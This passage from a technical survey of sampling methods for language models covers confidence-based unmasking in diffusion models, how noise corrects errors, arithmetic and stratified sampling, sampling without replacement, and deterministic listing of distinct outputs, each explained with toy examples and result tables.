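| Nothing | 14.8 | 0.91 |

Replacing the random weights with their average did little harm and halved the running time, but replacing the random tokens ruined the text. Its entropy was 0.91, equivalent to a 1,024-token text that uses only about two and a half tokens equally often. The worst text again got the best generative perplexity score. The repetition probably arises because the earliest drafts are pure noise, so the network's best guess at every position is some very common token.

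### Confidence-based unmasking

Masked models can take the most probable token without collapsing like this if they fill only some positions at each step. Confidence-based unmasking fills the positions where the network is most certain and leaves the others for later steps, when there is more context. Certainty can be measured by the top token's probability, its lead over the second, or how low the entropy is. LLaDA, a widely used masked model with 8 billion parameters, takes the top token by default, so the whole procedure is deterministic and gives one answer per prompt.

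Filling the easy positions first seems to help accuracy. *Sumi* (Ye, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) describes a uniform model with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch. A confidence-based sampler substantially raised the model's scores on tasks such as mathematics and code. This sampler settled tokens in a recognisable order across answers, while ancestral sampling settled them in no particular order.

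There is also a theoretical reason to let certainty decide how many positions to fill at once. Parallel updates go wrong when tokens depend on each other, and tokens that are nearly certain can't depend on each other much. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*, analysed a rule that keeps filling positions until their combined entropy passes a threshold, then runs the network again. To get within ε of the right distribution, measured by KL divergence, it needs a number of network runs that grows in proportion to

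H(X₀) / ε

apart from a logarithmic factor, where H(X₀) is the entropy of the texts the model is meant to produce. Predictable text therefore needs far fewer runs than it has tokens. But the rule they analysed takes positions in random order and draws the tokens at random, so the proof doesn't cover the usual practice of filling the most certain positions first.

### What confidence does to diversity

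The default decoder always gives the same answer, so users who want several answers raise the temperature, but the results have been disappointing. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes an experiment from earlier that year in which a masked model's pass@k rose more slowly with extra attempts under confidence-based unmasking than when the same model wrote from left to right. The researchers attributed this to the order in which tokens were unmasked. A solution often depends on a few uncertain tokens, such as the word that introduces one method or another. If the sampler leaves these until the surrounding tokens are filled in, only one choice still fits.

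*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found a different main cause and points out that researchers use the same name for two rules. One picks the position whose top token has the highest probability, then draws a token there at random. The other, low-confidence remasking, draws a token at every masked position, then keeps only the draw with the highest probability. The two rules make identical choices at temperature 0, which helps explain why people confuse them, but they behave very differently at higher temperatures.

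Suppose m positions are still masked, and the same token is the most probable at each of them, with probability c. Under the first rule, the next token to be fixed is a less likely one with probability 1 − c. Under the second, that happens only if every position draws a less likely token, which has probability

(1 − c)ᵐ

With c = 0.1 and 128 positions, the first rule gives 90% and the second about 0.00014%. The second figure rises as fewer positions remain, but only 7% of the tokens in the finished text are less likely ones, compared with 90% under the model's probabilities. Even at an infinite temperature, where all 20 tokens in the example are equally likely to be drawn, the share reaches only 15%.

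This also fits the finding that LLaDA's sampler became less diverse as the number of steps rose, even with exact probabilities. With more steps, the sampler keeps fewer of its draws at each step, so it filters them more strictly.

On LLaDA itself, low-confidence remasking mostly chose the most likely token, even at high temperatures. When Jeon and colleagues switched to the first rule, pass@k became comparable to that of left-to-right generation. The first rule also postpones uncertain positions, so postponement can't have been the main problem. Starting with the most uncertain position and then following the first rule gave a higher pass@k than left-to-right generation.

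The first rule also preserves the model's probabilities. By the chain rule, a sampler can fill positions in any order and still give each complete text the right probability, as long as it fills one position at a time, draws from the unmodified distribution, and uses a network whose predictions are consistent with one another. The order can therefore be deterministic without reducing fidelity. Letting the drawn tokens influence which draws are kept distorts the distribution.

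A related technique masks doubtful tokens again after the sampler fills them in. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that this raised pass@1 by about 2.6% on average at a temperature of 0.8, but the gain shrank with more attempts. At a temperature of 1.5, the gain was 1.6% for one attempt and 0.3% for 64.

A model can also produce different answers without randomness if the token choices in each answer depend on the others. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, ran ten copies of LLaDA at temperature 0, which would normally give ten identical answers. Their method updated the copies one after another at each step, and lowered a token's logit in each copy according to how many of the others had already put that token in the same position. On grade-school mathematics, a vote among the ten answers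 was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a vote among ten random answers and 70.2% for a single greedy answer. The penalty deliberately changes the model's probabilities, so these answers are not samples from the model's original distribution.

### The argument that noise corrects errors

All the methods so far treat fresh randomness as unnecessary. Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh (2026), in *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion*, argue that it can correct errors. They start from discrete probability flow, a sampler that another group introduced in 2023.

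Suppose that, over a short interval, a random sampler switches some position from A to B in 5% of all runs and from B to A in 3%. Discrete probability flow makes only the net change, switching 2% of runs from A to B and none from B to A. Both methods end the interval with the same proportions of A and B, so the offsetting 3% in each direction are redundant transitions. Without them, the sampler makes far fewer changes, though it still makes some random draws to choose which runs switch.

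Redundant transitions cancel out only if the proportions are already right. Suppose A and B should each have a probability of 0.5, but earlier mistakes have left A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. If a tenth of each switches to the other, A loses 0.07 and gains 0.03, which brings it to 0.66 and reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.16. Discrete probability flow would make no switches here, since the correct flows in the two directions are equal, so the error would stay at 0.20.

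More noise also has a cost. Every switch relies on the network's predictions, which are themselves imperfect, so a sampler that makes more switches lets in more new error. Yuan and colleagues' bound contains both effects:

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ Aₖ Dₖ + Bₖ εₖ

Dₖ is the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one after k steps, and εₖ is the error in the network's latest prediction. Noise lowers Aₖ, the share of the old error that survives the step, and raises Bₖ, the share of the new error that enters.

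They compare discrete probability flow with a very noisy sampler, which predicts the clean text at each step and then corrupts it again to the next noise level. Suppose the share of intact tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, and prediction alone would preserve at most 80% of an existing error. Then A is 0.96 and B is 0.2 for discrete probability flow, while A is 0.48 and B is 0.6 for the noisy sampler. The noisy sampler's bound includes half as much of the accumulated error but three times as much of the new error, so it is lower only if the accumulated error is more than about 0.83 times the new error.

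The result is an upper limit on the error, so a sampler whose limit is smaller than another's isn't proven to do better. The formula also covers only a single position. In the extension to many positions, the guaranteed reduction in error can become negligible as the text gets longer. The paper's example is a distribution that contains only repeated symbols, such as AAAA and BBBB. If a sampler produces AAAA too often, changing one token at a time does little to correct it, because every text between AAAA and BBBB, such as AABB, is outside the distribution.

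Noise also corrects errors less effectively when the vocabulary is large. When the corruption process leaves half of the tokens intact, it reduces an error in the distribution, measured by KL divergence, to at most 25% of its size with two possible tokens, 44% with 15 and almost 50% with 50,000. Language models have large vocabularies, so they are close to the worst case of 50%, which is all that masked corruption guarantees for any vocabulary size.

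### Tests with 15 states and with images

Yuan and colleagues first tested the argument on a single variable with 15 possible values and a known distribution, so they could calculate every prediction exactly. With exact predictions, discrete probability flow reached a low error in fewer steps than the random sampler. They then corrupted the predictions in the last tenth of the process by multiplying them by random numbers between 0 and 1. With many steps, the random sampler now ended closer to the true distribution. The experiment clearly shows that the trade-off exists, though real networks make systematic mistakes rather than independent random ones.

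Trained image models showed the same pattern. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

| Sampler | Network runs | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete probability flow | 32 | 33.66 | 30.61 |
| Discrete probability flow | 512 | 46.47 | 39.07 |
| Random | 32 | 316.35 | 390.57 |
| Random | 512 | 6.09 | 17.08 |
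| Churn and restart | 26 | 10.80 | 20.44 |
| Churn and restart | 54 | 11.37 | 15.90 |
| Churn and restart | 446 | 16.69 | 25.33 |

With 32 network runs, the random sampler's images were unusable, because it has to make many switches and long steps make each one inaccurate. With 512 runs, its images were far better than discrete probability flow's, which got worse beyond 32 runs.

The last three rows are for Discrete Churn and Restart Sampling, which Yuan and colleagues designed to get the benefits of both. It uses discrete probability flow to remove noise until the noise level falls from 1 to 0.7. It then corrupts the draft again, back up to 0.8, and repeats that stretch. Adding this noise doesn't require running the network, since the corruption process is known exactly. Within the repeated stretch, the sampler also adds a very small amount of noise, the "churn", before each step. On CelebA,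 it produced better images with 54 network runs than the random sampler did with 512. On CIFAR-10, its best score, at 26 runs, was worse than the random sampler's 6.09.

Some of the method's gains come from calculating each step more accurately inside the repeated stretch, rather than from noise. The position of that stretch matters a great deal, and Yuan and colleagues found it by trying different windows and comparing image scores. In one search on CIFAR-10, restarting between 0.7 and 0.8 gave a score of 11.00, while restarting between 0.3 and 0.4 gave 70.56.

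### Language gives a different answer

The error-correcting effect largely disappeared when Yuan and colleagues tested text. They tested UDLM, the uniform model from the herding experiments, on news sentences, and MDLM, a masked model, on web text. The table includes two versions of ReMDM, which adds noise to a masked model by masking some finished tokens again. The entropy figures are comparable only within each model.

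| Model | Sampler | Network runs | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDLM | Random | 128 | 186.79 | 6.89 |
| UDLM | Near-deterministic | 128 | 190.66 | 6.90 |
| UDLM | Churn and restart | 110 | 333.73 | 7.12 |
| MDLM | Ordinary | 1,024 | 105.07 | 5.64 |
| MDLM | ReMDM, "loop" version | 1,024 | 175.02 | 5.76 |
| MDLM | ReMDM, "cap" version | 1,024 | 356.62 | 5.88 |

On UDLM, removing the redundant transitions made almost no difference, and restarting made the text much less predictable. On MDLM, extra noise raised perplexity too. Entropy rose in each case, so some of the increase in perplexity may come from the added noise acting like a higher temperature. ReMDM's creators had reported improvements, but they combined it with top-p sampling, and Yuan and colleagues found that the benefit vanished without it. That fits their bound, because resampling more tokens lets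 in more errors than it removes if each new draw can come from the unreliable tail.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that parallel updates are the bigger problem in text. Noise that changes each position separately can't easily fix a mismatch between two words, just as it can't turn AAAA into BBBB.

Gourevitch and colleagues' results also suggest that text models don't need redundant transitions. A faster version of their sampler uses the same reduced rates as discrete probability flow. On web text with 8 steps, it cut switches from about seven per position to one and halved the running time, with similar quality.

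A model that can revise its output doesn't necessarily correct its errors. Ye and colleagues gave Sumi up to seven extra passes over its finished answers. Most of these passes overwrote at least one token, but no more than 1% of the tokens ended up different, and only one of 120 final answers changed. The test used only 30 questions for each of four tasks, and its sampler favoured changes the model was confident in. A noisier sampler might have revised more.

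### How far this conflicts with herding

Suzuki and colleagues' herding sampler improved CIFAR-10 images even with 1,000 steps, where Yuan and colleagues' argument would favour noise. The two sets of image results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods remove different things. Discrete probability flow removes redundant transitions and keeps some random draws, while herding removes the draws but not the transitions. Without a margin, herding can switch back and forth far more often than a random sampler. The exponential residual flow, in its basic form, is also deterministic after the start and still makes redundant switches. The error-correction argument concerns how much probability the sampler exchanges between tokens, so it doesn't in itself favour fresh random numbers. It is an open question whether switches on a deterministic schedule shrink errors as well as random ones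 do, since the proof assumes that each switch depends only on the current draft.

The text results point to the same distinction. On UDLM, making the sampler nearly deterministic by dropping redundant transitions left generative perplexity at about 190. Herding more than halved perplexity on a public copy of the same model and also lowered entropy. Less noise alone can't explain a drop that large, so herding must be choosing different tokens, as expected if it sharpens the distribution.

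The image results are harder to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues used a model whose corruption mostly moves a pixel to a nearby brightness, whereas the herding tests used uniform corruption. With random sampling, Yuan's model reached a distance of 6.09, compared with 32.64 for the model that herding improved. Herding may have helped because that weaker model left more errors for sharpening to remove. One way to test this would be to run herding, discrete probability flow and a random sampler at several temperatures on the same image model.

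## Can several outputs be spread apart while each still follows the model's probabilities?

Self-consistency, minimum Bayes risk selection and pass@k all need several outputs for the same prompt. Independent random draws can produce the same output more than once, which wastes some of the computation. In the toy model, two draws give the same text with probability 0.33² + 0.27² + 0.36² + 0.04², or 31%.

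The waste is much larger when a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. In *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models*, Shi, Bieber and Sutton (2020) drew 1,280 routes per problem from a network trained on the travelling-salesman problem. For 20-city problems, all but five or six of the routes were duplicates on average, compared with only 219 duplicates for 100-city problems.

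### One random shift for the whole set

Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, start from the earlier method of choosing a whole text with one random number. Each text owns a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability: AA up to 0.33, AB up to 0.60, BA up to 0.96 and BB the rest. Arithmetic sampling places N evenly spaced points on the line and moves them all by the same random amount b, with any point that passes 1 re-entering at 0:

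uᵢ = (i/N + b) mod 1, for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

With N = 2 and b = 0.2, the points are 0.2 and 0.7, which select AA and BA. The two points are always 0.5 apart, and no text's interval is wider than 0.36, so the points can never select the same text.

| Pair of outputs | Two independent draws | Two evenly spaced points |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BA | 23.8% | 46% |
| AB and BA | 19.4% | 26% |
| AA and AB | 17.8% | 20% |
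| AB and BB | 2.2% | 8% |
| AA and BB | 2.6% | 0% |
| BA and BB | 2.9% | 0% |
| The same text twice | 31.3% | 0% |

Each output still follows the model's probabilities exactly. Because b is uniformly random, each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so it lands in BA's stretch 36% of the time. This matches the table, where BA appears in 72% of the pairs and, since each pair has two places, fills 36% of the places.

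Averages over the set are also unbiased, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other. If BA is the only correct answer, the average share of correct outputs is 36% with either method, but the standard deviation of that share falls from 34 percentage points with independent draws to 22 with spaced ones.

Larger sets can't always avoid duplicates. In a faithful set of N outputs, a text with probability p must appear Np times on average, so BA must appear an average of 1.44 times in a set of four. A method that never repeats a text therefore can't follow the model's probabilities if any text has a probability above 1/N. Even spacing keeps repeats to a minimum, and BA appears once or twice in every set of four.

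The spacing must be exactly 1/N for this to work. Vilnis and colleagues define it as 1/(N + 1), which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. With two points, BA would then appear twice in 2.7% of runs. Their claim that any text with a probability above 1/(N + 1) must appear is also false. With a single point, it would mean that a text with probability 0.6 always appears.

A program doesn't need to calculate the stretches for all possible texts. It picks the token whose segment contains u, then rescales that segment to run from 0 to 1:

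u′ = (u − ℓ) / p

Here ℓ is where the token's segment starts and p is the token's probability. For u = 0.7, the first token is B, and u′ = (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25, which selects A next. Each output depends only on its own u, so different machines can generate the outputs without communicating.

The proof assumes that u has unlimited digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, and about 53 choices between two equally likely tokens use them up. In a long answer, rounding errors would determine the later tokens unless the program added fresh random digits.

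### Shared openings and token order

All texts with the same opening occupy one continuous stretch of the line, as wide as the opening's probability. In the toy model, texts that start with B occupy 0.60 to 1. That stretch is only 0.40 wide, so two points 0.5 apart can't both land in it, whereas two independent draws both start with B 16% of the time. Among N evenly spaced outputs, an opening with probability p appears Np times, rounded up or down.

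Points that are close together usually select outputs that share a long opening. The exception is a pair on either side of a boundary, such as 0.599 and 0.601, which select AB and BA.

The spacing therefore mainly affects the early choices. With 40 outputs, it stops guaranteeing separation once each draft's opening has a probability below 1/40, which takes about five even two-way choices. If those choices are between phrases such as "First, we" and "To begin", the spacing separates the drafts by phrasing rather than by method. Near-certain tokens barely narrow the stretch, so they have little effect on when the guarantee ends.

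The order of the tokens on the line affects which texts appear together, but not how often each one appears. If BB came before BA in the toy model, BB would occupy 0.60 to 0.64 and BA 0.64 to 1. AA and BA would then appear together in 38% of pairs, down from 46%, and BB would appear with AA instead of AB.

Ordering words so that those with similar meanings are next to each other could spread the outputs across meanings. *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) suggests this but used a random order in its tests. *QuasiMoTTo* sorts the tokens at each step from most to least probable.

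### Tests on translation and arithmetic

Vilnis and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a small text-to-text model, on English-to-French translation. They generated 5, 10 or 20 translations of each sentence and recorded the BLEU score of the best one.

| Translations per sentence | Independent draws | Arithmetic sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.74 | 43.20 | 44.15 |
| 10 | 45.90 | 46.62 | 47.00 |
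| 20 | 48.68 | 49.39 | 49.94 |

The scores for both kinds of sampling are the best from eight temperatures, which gives them an advantage in the comparison with beam search. The average translation was no better with arithmetic sampling than with independent draws, as expected from the theory. Arithmetic sampling did give more precise estimates of a sentence's average BLEU. With 16 translations, their standard deviation was about half that of estimates from independent draws.

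Amballa and colleagues tested whether spreading outputs apart helps methods that combine several answers. They gave the models eight worked examples, generated 40 answers to each GSM8K math problem and took a majority vote. Arithmetic sampling raised accuracy by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma 7B and 3.25 for Llama 2 7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points.

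Amballa and colleagues also used minimum Bayes risk selection to choose among translations into English. With five candidates, COMET, a neural network trained to score translations, rated the chosen ones 0.45 to 0.89% higher under arithmetic sampling. This comparison put the independent draws at a disadvantage because, to simulate small sets, the researchers picked independent outputs from a larger pool with replacement but took the spaced outputs at regular intervals. Picking five outputs with replacement from a pool of 40 repeats at least one of them 23% of the time, even if all 40 differ. The mathematics results avoid this problem because they used all 40 outputs. A significance test on translation with 40 candidates also favoured arithmetic sampling.

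The proof of unbiasedness covers averages, so it can't be used to predict how spacing affects a majority vote. If spacing brings the votes closer to the model's true proportions, it should help when the correct answer narrowly leads and hurt when it narrowly trails. Spacing mostly controls how an answer begins, so one would expect smaller gains from this effect than those seen on GSM8K.

### A ceiling on pass@k

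*QuasiMoTTo*, from July 2026, tests the idea on newer models and works out how much any such method could gain. If one output solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k outputs solves it can't exceed the sum of their individual chances:

pass@k ≤ min(1, kp)

If each output has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct cannot exceed kp or 100%, whichever is smaller. This limit applies to any sampler whose individual outputs follow the model's probabilities. Independent draws achieve 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 65%, against a ceiling of 100%. Spreading outputs apart can gain much less on very easy or very hard problems.

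The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle: reaching a target number by arithmetic, finding a path through a maze, Sudoku, and inferring a rule from rows of coloured cells. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and trained the smaller one on 50,000 solved examples for each of the first three puzzles. Evenly spaced points needed 25 to 47% fewer outputs than independent draws to reach the same pass@k, and came close to the ceiling.

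These puzzles suit the method particularly well. A Sudoku normally has one solution, so if the model writes only the completed grid, only one text is correct. That text occupies one unbroken stretch of width p, and the probability that at least one of k evenly spaced points lands in it is exactly min(1, kp).

A mathematics problem with written workings has a huge number of correct texts scattered along the line. If they lie in many thin, irregular slices, spaced points should hit them about as often as independent ones. Spaced points can also do worse. If the correct texts occupy 0 to 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.6, two points half the line apart are always both right or both wrong, so at least one is right 20% of the time, compared with 36% for independent draws. The tests used outputs of at most 280 tokens, and the researchers leave long reasoning to future work.

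In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) found no gain in variety when the items of interest were scattered in this way. They asked Qwen2.5 7B to list concepts from US law and generated 2,048 short lists in each of eight runs. Their points came from the Van der Corput sequence, a fixed series (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, …) that keeps filling in the largest gaps, and they shifted the whole series by a different amount in each run.

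| Method | Distinct concepts, 16-token lists | Distinct concepts, 32-token lists | Overlap between runs, 16 tokens | Overlap between runs, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Corput points | 164.4 | 356.6 | 0.316 | 0.293 |
| Random points | 161.6 | 358.2 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Ordinary sampling | 154.8 | 365.9 | 0.271 | 0.275 |

The standard deviations of the concept counts were between 9 and 24, so the differences in variety are noise. Even random points and ordinary sampling, which should in theory give the same results, differed by about seven concepts. Runs with Van der Corput points overlapped more, so the main benefit of these points was repeatability.

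Without a shift, the Van der Corput points involve no randomness, but each output no longer follows the model's probabilities. For example, a single fixed point at 0.5 always selects AB in the toy model. Vilnis and colleagues show that averages over evenly spaced fixed points are biased for small sets but approach the correct value as the number of points grows.

### Calculations that assume independence

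GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning, rewards the answers to a problem that score above their group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If each answer succeeds with probability 0.1, eight independent answers all fail 43% of the time. A sampler at the ceiling would reduce this to 20%.

In *QuasiMoTTo*'s maze and Sudoku tests, coordinated sampling reached the same accuracy in half as many training steps. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts but at most an eighth of the time, the range where the method should help most.

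Comparing an answer with the rest of its group introduces a bias if the answers depend on each other. Researchers often correct such biases by giving more weight to combinations that come up too rarely, but this can't work for combinations that never come up, such as AA and BB in the toy model with two evenly spaced points.

*QuasiMoTTo* also tests a looser method, stratified sampling, which divides the line into k equal slices and draws one random point in each. Points in neighbouring slices can fall close together, so two outputs from the toy model are both AB 6.8% of the time. Stratified sampling had a lower pass@k than even spacing but worked better for training, which the researchers suspect is due to its smaller bias.

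The standard formula for estimating pass@k from a larger batch also fails, because it averages over every subset of k outputs and is only valid if each subset resembles k fresh draws. Four neighbouring points out of eight, for example, cover only half the line, while a fresh set of four would be spread evenly across all of it. Taking every second point works, since those four are evenly spaced and randomly shifted, as a fresh set would be.

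### Drawing without replacement

Drawing without replacement prevents duplicates by removing each text once it has appeared and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. If the first draw from the toy model is BA, the second is AA with probability 0.33/0.64 = 0.52. Gumbel-top-k draws k texts this way in one step by adding Gumbel noise to every text's log-probability and keeping the k highest scores. The text with the highest score is an ordinary random draw from the model, as in Gumbel-max sampling, and each subsequent text is a random draw from those that remain.

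The set as a whole no longer follows the model's probabilities. In a set of two, BA appears 68.5% of the time, compared with 72% in a faithful set, and BB appears 9.7% of the time instead of 8%. The distortion grows with the size of the set. In a set of four, every text appears exactly once, so BB makes up a quarter of the outputs even though its probability is only 0.04.

A real model can produce too many texts to score individually. Stochastic beam search, the method in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, finds the k highest-scoring texts without scoring them all. It relies on the fact that, with Gumbel noise, the highest score in a group of texts follows a Gumbel distribution centred on the log of their total probability.

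max_{i ∈ S} (log pᵢ + gᵢ) ~ Gumbel(log Σ_{i ∈ S} pᵢ)

The program can therefore draw the best score among all texts that start with B before it knows what those texts are. When it extends a draft, it draws a score G for each extension and adjusts the scores so that the highest equals the draft's own score, G_draft. With Z as the highest score before adjustment, the adjusted score is

−log(exp(−G_draft) − exp(−Z) + exp(−G))

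In the worked draw from the first section, A scored −0.696 and B scored 0.115. With k = 2, the search keeps both and extends them:

| Text | Score before adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| BA | −0.655 | 0.115 |
| BB | −1.719 | −1.514 |
| AA | −0.437 | −0.696 |
| AB | −1.222 | −1.349 |

BA and AA are selected because they have the two highest adjusted scores. In a longer text, the search would drop the other two drafts without affecting the result, because no continuation can score higher than its draft. Making a fresh draw at every step to decide which drafts survive would not work, because an unlikely draft would have to be drawn every time.

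In translating 3,003 English sentences into French, stochastic beam search did better than diverse beam search at the same level of variety, whether judged by the average translation or the best one in each set. Ordinary sampling had higher average quality but less variety, possibly because it repeated good translations.

### Correcting the averages

A plain average over texts drawn without replacement is biased. If BA is the only correct answer, the average share of correct texts in a set of two is 34.3% in the long run instead of 36%. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* corrects this by weighting each text by pᵢ/qᵢ, where

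qᵢ = 1 − exp(−pᵢ e^(−κ))

and κ is the highest score that missed the cut. Here qᵢ is the chance that a text with probability pᵢ would score above κ. In the example, κ is −1.349, AB's score. BA's weight is then 0.36/0.750 = 0.48 and AA's is 0.33/0.720 = 0.46. This run estimates BA's probability at 0.48, but the average over many runs is exactly 0.36.

Individual estimates vary a lot, so the paper recommends dividing the weights by their sum, which reduces this variation but introduces some bias. In tests on three sentences, at temperatures below 0.5, the rescaled estimates of average BLEU varied less than those from ordinary sampling. At 0.5, where duplicates are rarer, the two methods were about equally good.

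### One new output at a time

Stochastic beam search requires the number of outputs to be set in advance, but a programmer who can test each candidate would rather stop at the first one that works. UniqueRandomizer, which Shi and colleagues introduced, draws outputs one at a time, without replacement. It stores a tree of the prefixes it has visited, along with the probability remaining under each one.

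Suppose the first output from the toy model is BA. UniqueRandomizer subtracts 0.36 from BA, from B and from the total, which leaves 0.60 for A and 0.04 for B. The next output therefore starts with A with probability 0.60/0.64, or 94%. If it starts with B, it must be BB. The tree also saves computation because the program doesn't have to rerun the network on an opening it has already visited.

Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,386 descriptions of C++ programs, using the best temperature for each method. UniqueRandomizer needed 47 attempts on one group of descriptions and 66 on another to match the success rate of 100 independent attempts. After 100 attempts, its success rates were 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points higher than those of independent sampling.

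The effect of sampling distinct routes for the travelling-salesman problem depended on how often independent draws repeated the same routes. With 20 cities, 100 distinct routes gave a better result than 1,280 independent ones. With 100 cities, using 1,280 distinct routes only reduced the excess length from 2.31% to 2.28%.

Each draw can start only after the previous one has updated the tree. To reduce the delay, Shi and colleagues draw a batch of distinct outputs with stochastic beam search, update the tree, and then draw another batch. They also show how to draw suitable Gumbel scores after the outputs have been sampled, so the same weights can correct the averages.

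| Method | Random numbers used | Duplicates | Parallel running | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | At least one per token | Possible for any text | No communication needed | Unbiased |
| Even spacing of 1/k | One for the whole set | Only texts with probability above 1/k | No communication needed | Unbiased |
| Stratified sampling | One per output | Possible between neighbouring slices | No communication needed | Unbiased |
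| Stochastic beam search | One per possible extension of each draft | None | Must compare drafts after every token | Biased without weights |
| UniqueRandomizer | One per token | None | One output or batch at a time | Biased without weights |

### Different texts with the same meaning

None of these methods takes meaning into account. Two long answers that differ by a comma count as distinct, and long texts are rarely identical even when the draws are independent. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to drawing without replacement, and proposes choosing a varied subset from a pool of random outputs. It compares their embeddings and favours sets whose members are both probable and dissimilar. For two outputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a cosine similarity of c, the set's probability is proportional to

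(p₁ p₂)^(1/T) × (1 − c²)

The last factor is 0.10 when the similarity is 0.95, and 0.75 when the similarity is 0.5. The temperature T controls how much the outputs' own probabilities count.

The method helped with ambiguous requests for database queries, where it found more of the valid interpretations at a given level of accuracy. On GSM8K, it made sets of ten answers more varied but didn't solve more problems. Its pass@10 was 91.5%, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling at the best temperature. The most varied setting also reduced the accuracy of individual answers from 68.2% to 50.2%. Each selected answer no longer follows the model's probabilities, because its chance of selection depends on what else is in the set.

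## What is gained by listing distinct outputs instead of sampling them?

Sampling without replacement prevents duplicates but still uses random numbers. A program can instead list distinct outputs by a fixed rule, starting with the greedy answer and branching off from it. Apart from rounding effects, the list is the same every time.

### Branching from the greedy answer

Priority Sampling and Distinct Leaf Enumeration share this procedure:

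1. Generate an answer greedily. At each step, store the tokens that greedy decoding passed over, along with the text before them.
2. Pick the best stored alternative and go back to the point where it arose.
3. Use that token in place of the greedy one, then finish the answer greedily, storing new alternatives along the way.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough answers or no alternatives remain.

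The program uses each alternative only once, so it can't produce the same text twice. Like UniqueRandomizer, it also reuses the openings that answers share.

Priority Sampling (Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues, 2024, in *Priority Sampling of Large Language Models for Compilers*) ranks alternative tokens by their individual probabilities. Distinct Leaf Enumeration (Li and colleagues, April 2026) instead ranks them by the probability of the whole output up to and including the alternative token.

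In the toy model, both methods start with AA and store two alternatives: B as the first token, with a probability of 0.4, and B as the second token, with a probability of 0.45 after A. Priority Sampling picks the larger of these two probabilities, 0.45, and produces AB. Distinct Leaf Enumeration compares the probability of starting with B, 0.4, with that of starting with AB, 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so it goes back to the first token and produces BA.

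For k independent draws, the expected coverage is

Σₓ Q(x) × (1 − (1 − Q(x))ᵏ)

where Q(x) is the probability of output x. The toy model gives:

| Outputs | Independent draws | Priority Sampling | Distinct Leaf Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Listing the k most probable texts gives the highest possible coverage. Neither method is guaranteed to do this, since both start with the greedy answer, AA, instead of the most probable text, BA.

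The two rankings differ more in longer texts. Suppose the first 20 tokens of the greedy answer each have a probability of 0.6, and the next step offers an alternative with a probability of 0.45. Priority Sampling ranks this alternative above a 0.4 alternative to the first token. Distinct Leaf Enumeration gives the first-token alternative a score about 24,000 times as high as the later one.

### Priority Sampling on a compiler

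Grubisic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make compiled programs smaller. It reads a program and lists optimisation steps for LLVM, a widely used compiler. Its training examples came from an autotuner, a search program that spent 13 minutes on each program and tried about 37,000 options. The researchers tested the model on 50,000 new programs and kept the best list from each set of outputs. The table shows the average reduction in code size compared with the compiler's standard setting for small code.

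| Method | 1 output | 5 outputs | 30 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Sampling | 2.69% | 4.55% | 5.00% | 5.09% |
| Top-p, temperature 1.2 | 1.80% | 4.05% | 4.61% | 4.80% |
| Top-p, temperature 1.4 | −1.19% | 3.99% | 4.63% | 4.86% |
| Random optimisation steps | −12.56% | 1.60% | 2.36% | 2.76% |

After 30 outputs, Priority Sampling slightly outperformed the 4.98% achieved by the autotuner that supplied its training examples. Top-p sampling produced both repeated and incoherent outputs, with an average of fewer than 5 unique, coherent outputs in 100.

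Priority Sampling also blocked tokens that would break the required format. Without this filter, it still reached 4.93% after 30 outputs and 5.12% after 100, so the filter doesn't explain its lead. Ranking alternatives by the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the opening made little difference, reaching 4.96% after 30 outputs.

The task is well suited to listing because the format limits what the model can write and the compiler measures every result, so the best output is known.

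### Listing everything above a threshold

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) used a different listing method on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. The program abandons a partial output as soon as its probability falls below a threshold. Adding tokens can't raise that probability, so the program finds every output above the threshold, by the same logic as exact search for the mode.

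They ran it on 16 versions of each puzzle, made by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The model then scored each candidate on 16 further versions, and the two with the best scores became its guesses.

| Method | Puzzles with a correct candidate | Candidates per puzzle | Generation time | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9 h 39 min | 67.6% |
| Four random samples per version | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39 h 47 min | 70.8% |
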